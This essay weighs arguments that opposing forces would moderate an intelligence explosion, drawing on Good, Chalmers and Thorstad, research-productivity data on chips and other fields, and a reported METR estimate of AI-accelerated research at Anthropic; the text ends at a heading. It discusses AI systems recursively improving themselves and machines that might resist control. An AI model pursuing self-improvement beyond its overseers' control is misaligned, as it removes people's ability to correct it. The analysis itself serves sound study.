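# The technological singularity as a balancing process: arguments for and against

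## What the balancing claim says, and the argument it answers

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes faster than people can predict or control. Most writers who expect one think artificial intelligence will bring it about. They argue that once machines are better than people at AI research, they will build better machines, which will build still better ones, at a rising pace. This proposed process is called an intelligence explosion. The balancing claim is that opposing forces within technological development will moderate any such explosion and keep humanity's relationship with AI stable. Proposed forces include the growing difficulty of research and the caution of researchers.

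### From von Neumann's remark to Good's argument

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, often by going to infinity. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

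That remark is not about intelligent machines, which the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made central to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that the essence of the event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed several routes to such intelligence besides AI, including large computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

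Writers have since used "singularity" in stronger and weaker senses, so they often argue at cross purposes. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates a loose sense (ever more rapid change with unpredictable consequences) from a strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and adopts a moderate one, an intelligence explosion whether or not anything becomes infinite. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for infinite change in finite time. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve even "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case. A proof that nothing becomes infinite would therefore refute the strict version but not the moderate one, which is the version people worry about.

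The argument for the moderate version goes back to a statistician, I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He stated it in three sentences. With the missing steps filled in, mostly as Chalmers fills them, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
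3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. So that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and to every one after it.
6. Therefore, once the first one exists, an intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault, given the definition. The argument depends most on step 5. A machine that can design a better successor may manage only a slight improvement after a long and expensive search, and the gains may shrink with each generation. The argument also moves without justification from "could" in step 5 to "follows" in step 6, since the next machine gets built only if somebody wants it, pays for it and is free to build it. Almost everything in the balancing claim is an objection to either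 step 5 or the move from it to step 6.

The argument in steps 1 to 6 concerns only the pace of the explosion, though Good also cared how it would end. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Six years earlier, in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had written that whether the explosion led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

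### Five opposing forces

No single text states the balancing claim in full. It is easiest to examine as five separate claims, because the evidence for one does little for the others:

1. Returns diminish. Each further improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last, so the chain of better machines slows down on its own.
2. Inputs run short. Research needs chips, electricity, data and human judgement, and the scarcest of them sets the pace.
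3. Defences and rivals answer each threat. New means of attack call forth new means of protection, and competitors keep any one AI or state from getting far enough ahead to dominate.
4. People slow down. Companies, governments and publics see danger growing and choose restraint.
5. Creators foresee what could destroy them. Inventors recognise a ruinous technology early enough to avoid it or to build the safeguard first.

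*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), gives the fullest statement of the claims about returns and inputs. Vinge had already sketched a world in which they were true in 1993. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the growing complexity of chip design. People would have very powerful computers but be unable to improve them further, and the period would look like both a golden age and the end of progress.

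Parts of the claim about rivals appear in several places. Chalmers points out that a machine of greater-than-human intelligence may be subject to controls from others of its kind, as long as a machine intent on building its own successors does not come first. In one scenario in *Technological Singularity* (2026), by the philosopher Adrià Harillo Pla, an advanced AI welcomes competitors because competition improves it. This is one of six scenarios that he places midway between pairs of familiar extremes. Most of the extremes come from the physicist Max Tegmark's list of possible AI futures. For example, he places shared governance, with AI in an advisory role, between an AI that rules as a benevolent dictator and a humanity that destroys itself. He also allows for a mixture, in which an AI behaves differently in different places. This is the closest the recent literature comes to describing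 balance as a whole, but it describes only outcomes. He names no force that would move the world toward the middle rather than the extremes, and in several of the six scenarios the AI itself chooses moderation.

*Could Self-Awareness Naturally Regulate Superintelligence?* (Latta, 2025) proposes a balancing force within the AI itself. Under its *Recursive Brake Hypothesis*, an AI with a lasting model of itself would restrain its own self-improvement. It would have four brakes: a wish to remain the same entity, a refusal to act beyond justified confidence, a check on harm to others, and a need to keep its purpose intelligible to itself. It would adopt an upgrade only if simulations gave, say, more than 99.999% confidence that the system would still work afterwards. Latta presents the hypothesis as a concept and lists simulations that might test it as future work. However, a developer who wants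 faster progress can train a different system without the brakes, which then gets ahead, and no simulation of a single agent would reveal this problem. Chalmers had seen the same weakness when he considered machines that decline to build their successors. If a system that greatly values building better ones comes first, that one system is enough for improvement to continue.

The evidence for the foresight claim comes from outside AI, in cases such as the chemicals that destroy ozone. On AI and weapons, the most relevant source is von Neumann (1955), *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune* magazine. He wrote that any attempt to find "automatically safe channels" for explosive progress must end in frustration (the passage is reprinted in the online post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*). He thought the remaining option was a long series of small, correct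 decisions, made day by day or year by year.

The balancing claim relies partly on diminishing returns and shortages, which affect everyone regardless of what they want, and partly on restraint and foresight, which exist only if particular people exercise them. Someone who counts on restraint and foresight as if they were laws of nature has less reason to exercise them. Defence falls in between, since attackers prompt it but somebody still has to pay for it.

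### Three meanings of "balance"

People who say that technology will "balance out" may mean that growth will be slower than the alarming forecasts predict, that the world will settle into some stable state, or that it will settle into one that is good for people. Each claim is stronger than the one before.

Slower growth does not bring a stable end state. An economy whose growth drops from 4% to 2% a year doubles every 35 years instead of every 18, but it keeps doubling. Similarly, an AI that improves at half the feared pace takes twice as long to reach the same abilities. The extra time may be very valuable, but only if people use it.

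A stable end state also need not be good, as two of the futures that Harillo Pla treats as extremes show. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps people as curiosities, with little freedom. In the "1984" scenario, which he takes from Orwell's novel, rulers hold a society in place by surveillance and social engineering. Both could last for a very long time, which is part of what makes them bad.

Evidence for the balancing claim tends to be evidence of slower growth, because growth can be measured, but people then use it to support the other two meanings as well. Those who hold the claim usually mean a stable relationship with AI that people can live with, and slower growth supports only the weakest part of that.

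### Feedback and the research equation

Feedback occurs when the output of a process becomes one of its inputs. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the sound and feeds it back to the amplifier until the loudspeaker howls. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off in a warm room and on again in a cold one. "Positive" and "negative" don't mean good and bad here, since negative feedback can hold a room at 5 degrees as reliably as at 20.

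The balancing claim requires negative feedback, which its five parts provide to different degrees. Defence and restraint are negative feedback if a bigger threat produces more of them. Diminishing returns only weaken the positive feedback. Whether the weakened feedback still produces runaway growth depends on how strong it remains, and there is an equation for this.

Cunningham and colleagues borrow the equation from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

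dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

In their use, A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, reaching a given level of AI capability takes half as much computing power. By one simple measure, the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2, A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. dA/dt is the rate at which A improves, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers raises that rate. With λ at 0.5, one percent more researchers raise it by half a percent. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

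Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ / A^β. When β is above zero, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless L rises too. A field can therefore progress steadily while its ideas get harder to find if it keeps hiring, as the computer-chip industry did.

AI gives A a second path for affecting its own growth, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. To account for both paths, the economists use an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Total elasticity, E, is the percentage rise in the rate of new improvements when A rises by one percent, with outside inputs such as human researchers held fixed and every feedback path counted. To calculate E, they multiply the elasticities along each path and add the results.

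For example, suppose the direct path, 1−β, contributes 0.5, which means ideas are quickly getting harder to find. Suppose also that one percent better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that one percent more capability speeds up research by 0.75%. The second path then contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. E is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the two paths together do not die out, though each would alone.

The threshold for E is 1, because the growth rate varies in proportion to A^(E−1). If E is below 1, growth slows as A rises. If E is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If E is above 1, growth speeds up without outside help, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. For example, if A rises tenfold, the growth rate falls to 63% of its initial value at E = 0.8, since 10^(−0.2) is 0.63, and rises to 158% at E = 1.2, since 10^(0.2) is 1.58. After a thousandfold rise,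 the figures are 25% and 398%.

If A starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year, then at E = 1.2 the equation becomes dA/dt = A^1.2, whose solution is A = 1 / (1 − 0.2t)^5, with t in years. At t = 5 the bracket reaches zero and A becomes infinite. In general, A becomes infinite after 1 / ((E − 1) × the starting growth rate), which here is 1 / (0.2 × 1) = 5 years.

| Years elapsed | A at E = 0.8 | A at E = 1 | A at E = 1.2 |
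|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, A is 2.5 in the decelerating process and 3.1 in the exploding one, a difference that measurement error could explain. By the fourth year, the two are easy to tell apart. But the decelerating process never levels off. At E = 0.8, A passes 3,000 after twenty years and keeps growing, so the process is balanced only in the weakest of the three meanings.

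No real quantity reaches infinity, because no real process keeps the same E all the way up. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways for E to fall. First, an AI may be good at improving only one component of a system. If the total computation is the sum of two equal parts and AI cuts one of them a hundredfold, the total falls by about half and can hardly fall further until somebody improves the other part. Second, a component may have a natural ceiling. A routine that already runs at 50% of the ideal efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Both produce what they call a growth spurt, a real but temporary acceleration. The underlying physical limits are finite energy and the speed of light, and both Chalmers and Hutter accept that known physics probably rules out the strict singularity.

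Thorstad uses human population to show how projecting an accelerating trend can fail. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to its past growth that reached infinity in 2026. Birth rates had fallen long before 2026 arrived.

Still, a ceiling on growth is reassuring only if it is low. In the table, A has grown 3,125-fold by the end of the fourth year, so a limit that takes effect only after that would rule out infinite growth but not an explosion. E is the quantity to watch, and a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts AI's feedback in 2026 below the threshold, though strengthening.

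### What Chalmers thought could stop it

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form thirteen years before the present wave of AI models. He uses AI to mean machines of at least human-level intelligence, AI+ to mean machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ to mean machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. The last premise comes from Good and rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

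He then sorts the ways it could fail. Some are structural, meaning that the loop itself does not amplify. One is that intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, which he finds implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the maximum. Another is that people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves. He replies that they might be able to emulate a brain and then improve on it.

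He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His example is a 10% gain in intelligence that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow, whereas a steady 10% gain per generation would give nearly a 14,000-fold increase after a hundred generations. Diminishing returns can describe both processes that stall almost at once and processes, like the one in the E = 0.8 column, that grow forever at a falling rate, so a sceptic has to show which kind AI research is.

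Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to lead to large differences in what gets designed. His example is Alan Turing, who he suggests was not so far from an average person, yet designed a computer. Thorstad objects, persuasively, that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without designing a computer. Chalmers has a better reply, which is that the proportionality thesis need only hold for enough generations to get far beyond human ability. If thinking machines also run much faster than people, modest gains in quality would be enough. That narrows the disagreement to how long the gains last, which is an empirical question.

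The correlation between abilities might also fail, so that a machine gets better and better at improving machines without getting better at much else that people care about, such as science or making peace. Chalmers answers that a superb designer could at least design systems with those other abilities, though he admits that how far this goes is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of the worry in which AI accelerates at "narrow" tasks, whose results are easy to check, while "broad" economic abilities lag because the data for them are lacking. The odd result would be an explosion inside the laboratory and ordinary growth outside. This would offer little safety, because writing software and finding its flaws are among the tasks that are easy to check.

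The remaining obstacles, which Chalmers calls defeaters, would keep an existing capacity from being used. War or a lack of resources might intervene. Chalmers grants that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of energy or something similar, but he thinks foreseeable energy would last for many generations of AI+. People might also not want to continue, or might stop others from continuing. He thinks these motivational defeaters are the most likely to prevent a singularity. Hutter agrees, but doubts that this is very likely.

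Chalmers, a careful defender of the explosion, sees human choice, the fourth force, as the main threat to it, rather than the growing difficulty of research. But he didn't think people would find it easy to hold back. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not block such research, because a foreign power would then get there first. Vinge had argued that bans in general merely assure that someone else succeeds. The balancing side can reply that this reasoning applies to a ban by one party, and loses force if rivals can stop together and check on each other.

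### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants at the outset that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that there is good reason to expect intelligence to grow so fast for so long. For example, in the model he cites from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time. It reaches a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

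Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that it deserves low credence until its advocates produce some. The best reply is that sharp accelerations have happened before. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of that size would make the economy double within months or weeks. Three growth rates are thin evidence for a fourth, and Hutter warns against careless selection of data in such plots, but they do suggest that a jump of this kind would be rare rather than unprecedented. Weaker versions of the claim also need less evidence. A tenfold speed-up in AI research for three years would not be a singularity in Thorstad's sense, but it would be enough to unsettle the world.

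Thorstad's main empirical point is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He says an AI doing research cannot escape this, because the difficulty lies in the problem regardless of who works on it.

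He is right about that, but the conclusion does not follow from it alone. In the research equation, β represents fishing-out, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as research proceeds, and it governs only the direct path. In AI research, each discovery also makes the researchers better, which was never true of drug discovery. Whether that improvement outruns the depletion of ideas is the question of whether E exceeds 1, and falling research productivity in other industries cannot answer it. Those industries do show that β is probably well above zero for AI too, so the second path, through better researchers, has a real deficit to make up.

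Bottlenecks are a separate constraint, because an algorithm's slowest part limits its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work can go faster and the rest cannot, even an infinite speed-up of the nine-tenths makes the whole only ten times faster. Thorstad adds that factories, mines and power plants take time to build, and that one process that can't be sped up is enough to hold up the loop. But a tenfold speed-up would still mean a decade of progress in a year. The slow tenth can also speed up once AI learns to help with it, and the money that better AI earns can buy more chips and power. It would be a mistake to assume either that a bottleneck is permanent or that it will disappear on schedule.

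His next objection concerns physical limits and draws on the history of chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, packing them closer produces dangerous heat, and a new plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers and Hutter both answer that the ultimate limits of computation are vastly higher than the capacity of today's machines or the human brain. This rules out those limits as a near-term brake, but heat, money and the time it takes to build a factory constrain progress much sooner. That practical half of the objection is part of the bottleneck argument and is only as strong as that argument.

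Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would be about 33 million times more intelligent than they were in 1972, and Thorstad challenges anyone who believes that to explain what it means.

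Whether intelligence appears to grow steadily or exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential climb in odds. Chalmers had noticed that any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. Proponents who claim that intelligence is growing exponentially have also chosen a scale. Total elasticity largely avoids this problem. It multiplies how strongly better algorithms raise capability by how strongly capability raises the pace of research. A change of scale that shrinks one of these numbers enlarges the other, so their product stays the same. Researchers can therefore find out whether a machine's growing intelligence is speeding up research without deciding how many times more intelligent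 it has become.

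## Computer chips: steady progress from ever more researchers

Computer chips are a good test of the claim that returns diminish, because their progress has been fast, regular and easy to measure. Since the early 1970s, chipmakers have doubled the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip about every two years. People call this trend Moore's law after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who in 1965 proposed a doubling every year and in 1975 revised it to every two years. With continuous compounding, doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year.

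We can't tell from the steady 35% growth alone whether better chips became harder to invent. That depends on how much research went into each doubling.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They describe how they counted researchers in an earlier working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). They added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's budget went on semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of skilled people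 the money could have hired. Dividing by pay lets them count spending on equipment alongside spending on people, and it gives less able researchers, who earn less, a smaller weight.

Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by the effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, the increase in researchers would have raised growth from 35% to 630% a year.

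The size of the fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. Stricter and looser definitions of semiconductor research give falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Intel's budget alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Missing early firms that later disappeared would be a more worrying error, because it would exaggerate the rise in research effort. To limit this error, Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

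In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentator at a Washington research centre objected to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, the commentator argued, so it was hardly surprising if going from 32 million to 64 million took 25 times as many people as going from one to two. The point is fair, and Bloom and colleagues partly concede it. They define an idea as a percentage improvement, and they say that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Each effective researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as one in 1971. But the percentage measure is the relevant one here, because an intelligence explosion means percentage growth that keeps rising.

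### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

To check whether chips were a special case, Bloom and colleagues did the same analysis for other fields. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year, while research on these crops multiplied. In medicine, they measured research effort by the number of publications on a disease and output by the years of life saved. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. Across publicly traded firms, research productivity fell by around 10% a year on average.

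| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Wheat (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | – |
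| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | about −5% | 3.1 |

The pattern has exceptions. Cotton research became more productive if crop protection is counted as part of it, and cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then began a long decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find at first. A young field could therefore show no diminishing returns for a decade and still run into them later.

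Research productivity across the American economy fell 41-fold from the 1930s, and the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Opening new product lines, as people did with steam power, electricity and gene editing, has therefore not offset the decline within existing ones.

### Working out β

The last column of the table shows β from the research equation, in which a technology grows at the rate L^λ / A^β. Here A is chip density, L is the effective number of researchers, and λ is set to 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

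For the growth rate to stay constant, research effort L has to grow as fast as A^β. When A grows 35% a year, A^β grows β × 35% a year. Research effort grew 6.8% a year, so β = 6.8 / 35 = 0.19, which Bloom and colleagues round to 0.2.

Chipmakers therefore needed about 15% more researchers after each doubling of density to keep the pace, since 2^0.2 is 1.15. For the whole economy, the working paper put β at 3.4 and the published article at 3.1, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also quotes a later revision to 2.4. At 3.1, each doubling of the economy's productivity raises the number of researchers required more than eightfold. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because density doubled so often, but returns diminished far less per doubling than in almost any other field on the list.

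If firms had kept their research effort at the 1971 level, the equation implies that density would have followed (1 + 0.07t)^5, with t in years since 1971. By 2014 chips would have been about 1,000 times denser than in 1971, instead of about three million times, and density would have been growing at 9% a year instead of 35%. Diminishing returns would have left chips about 3,000 times less dense than they actually were, but would not have stopped progress. This estimate assumes that one value of β holds throughout, which nobody can check, so it is only a rough guide to the strength of diminishing returns.

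### If research labour had grown with the technology

If research labour had grown in proportion to the technology itself, chips with 1% more transistors would have brought 1% more researchers. With λ at 1, this would add 1 to the total elasticity E. The direct path contributes 1 − β, or 0.8, so E would be 1.8. That is above the threshold of 1, so growth would accelerate despite the same diminishing returns. Starting from 35% a year, density would rise nearly tenfold in three years, instead of nearly threefold, and the equation would give an infinite density during the fourth year.

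The choice of λ hardly affects this. If researchers duplicate one another's work, so that λ is 0.75, the same data give a β of about 0.15 and an E of 1.6. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, does not change. As *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains, this ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research inputs when both grow steadily. It is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the whole economy. If labour grows in proportion to the technology, progress accelerates whenever the ratio is above 1. For the whole economy, the same assumption gives E = −2.1 + 1 = −1.1, far below the threshold.

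Even there, a large enough supply of new researchers from outside would speed up progress a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates what would happen if AI research effort grew rapidly for a decade after matching human effort. Productivity would end the decade about 50 times higher, a gain that would take more than 300 years at the normal pace.

Proportional growth is a strong assumption. The technology must either do research itself or bring in enough money for the number of researchers to grow as fast as the technology improves, and enough people must exist to fill those jobs. Under this assumption, an industry that began with a thousand researchers in 1971 would have needed three billion by 2014. Better computers did help engineers design better chips, but the measured β already includes that help because it is calculated from total results and total effort.

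Progress would have accelerated if each 1% of extra density had brought more than 0.2% more researchers, which is far less than a proportional increase. Effort grew 6.8% a year while density grew 35%, or almost exactly 0.2% for each 1%. If one credits all of that growth in effort to better chips, through higher sales and larger budgets, E comes to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, the value for steady exponential growth. This follows from the calculation of β, which starts from steady growth. Still, it suggests that a modest extra response would have been enough for acceleration, if there had been anywhere for the extra researchers to come from.

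Human history may offer one case in which people did multiply along with technology. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, by the systems theorist Heylighen, describes a model by Korotayev and colleagues in which technology sets how many people the Earth can feed, and more people make more inventions. While population keeps up with technology, E in this model is 2. The model reproduces more than 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962, though a close fit between two smooth rising curves is weaker evidence than it sounds. The feedback broke when birth rates fell and better technology stopped bringing proportionally more people, even though invention was going well.

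### New technologies or a ceiling

The inventor Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the history of computing gives reason to expect a singularity. He claimed that each method of computing improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then people switch to a new method and growth continues. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Moore's law describes the fifth method in his sequence, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He found that speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and computing to keep improving by other means.

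Kurzweil's plot shows output over time but not effort, so it cannot separate the contribution of new methods from that of ever larger budgets. His law does allow for growing budgets, because it includes the claim that people put more resources into a process as it becomes more effective. That makes his account compatible with falling research productivity in chips, but it also means that the trend depends on resources continuing to grow. The figure for the whole economy also counts against the idea that a new method resets the difficulty. Americans switched methods many times after the 1930s, and each percentage point of growth still took more and more researchers.

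The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew the opposite conclusion from similar curves. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, holds that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off at a ceiling. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply until they run short of grass. The usual formula is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

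where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which growth is halfway there, and a is the steepness. Modis knows Kurzweil's reply, that a new S-curve takes over as each old one flattens. He answers that the whole series of curves has an S-shaped envelope of its own, which flattens too.

From early data we can estimate how fast X is growing, but we can learn almost nothing about where it will stop. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the formula is so large that the 1 beside it makes no difference, so X is very nearly the pure exponential M × e^(a(t − t₀)). If the ceiling were ten times higher and the midpoint came (ln 10)/a years later, which is 6.6 years for something growing at 35%, the early part of the curve would be almost exactly the same.

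An exponential and an S-curve separate slowly. When growth has reached a fraction p of the ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by p/(1 − p), which is 1% when p is 1% and 15% when p is 13%. Modis takes 15% as the point at which nobody could confuse them. In his example, an exponential fits cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, and the two can be told apart only with later data.

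Modis and Kurzweil were both too pessimistic about transistors. Modis predicted that transistor numbers would rise less than eightfold from their 2012 level and reach a ceiling by the late 2020s. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips of 2022 had 114 billion transistors. Working back along the two-year trend gives about 3.6 billion for 2012, so the 2022 chips were already at about four times Modis's limit. Some of that count comes from larger chips rather than denser ones, which makes his error smaller but doesn't remove it. By the same figures, the trend was still running three years after the date by which Kurzweil expected it to end. These errors don't refute the principle that growth in transistor numbers must stop at some point.

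Modis also argues, much less convincingly, that no process can seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, so anything already causing alarm can grow by at most a factor of about 14. Chips are a counterexample. By the same two-year trend, chips in 1998 had about one four-thousandth as many transistors as those in 2022, yet computers were already changing how people worked. A technology starts to affect society when it becomes useful, which has no fixed relation to its ceiling.

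He also thinks that society curbs runaway trends, partly without anyone deciding to, and cites AIDS, population growth and deaths in car accidents. Of the writers on S-curves, he comes closest to making the full balancing claim. But in his examples the harm built up over years or decades, so people had time to see it and respond, and an intelligence explosion would shorten that time.

A positive β means that ideas are getting harder to find, but unlike an S-curve, it doesn't imply a ceiling. Evidence for a positive β is therefore not evidence that a ceiling is near.

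### The sign to look for in AI

Diminishing returns worked against progress in chips, but firms offset them for more than four decades by adding researchers and money. If budgets had stopped growing, progress would have slowed. In AI, the supply of research effort may respond to advances in the technology much more strongly than it did in chips, because AI can do some of the research. The relevant comparison is between the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the growth of total research effort, including the work done by AI.

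Research effort will be harder to measure for AI than it was for chips. Dividing budgets by wages makes less sense when much of the money buys computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no ready-made price index fits AI research, because the price of compute falls fast while wages do not.

Diminishing returns would be holding in AI if efficiency grew at a steady or falling rate while total effort multiplied, as it did in chips. Evidence that they are not enough on their own to keep progress from speeding up would be efficiency growing faster each year while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed level, so that the only new researchers were AI.

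## Anthropic in 2026: AI speeding up AI research

AI models can take over parts of an AI researcher's job, which chips could not do for the engineers who designed them. Better chips instead earned chipmakers the money to hire more engineers. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, researchers use each model to help build the next one. The company is therefore a good test of whether diminishing returns still hold back progress when a technology does some of the research needed to improve it.

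The most detailed evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

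### Twice the earlier pace

METR measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. On that version, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

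Anthropic has not released some of the models behind this figure. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's own estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. People who follow only public releases therefore see the acceleration later and less fully.

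The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it covers only the error in each model's score and not, for example, the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about the spread of difficulty among the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

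METR's overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate also depends on which models are compared. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the speed-up an illusion, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

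All these figures concern tasks with precise goals and checkable results, and much of research isn't like that. Even in programming, work that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. In March 2026, a study in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. But METR also found signs that the index has sometimes understated the growth of models' real-world effects, so the error could go in either direction.

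### How much of the speed-up came from AI

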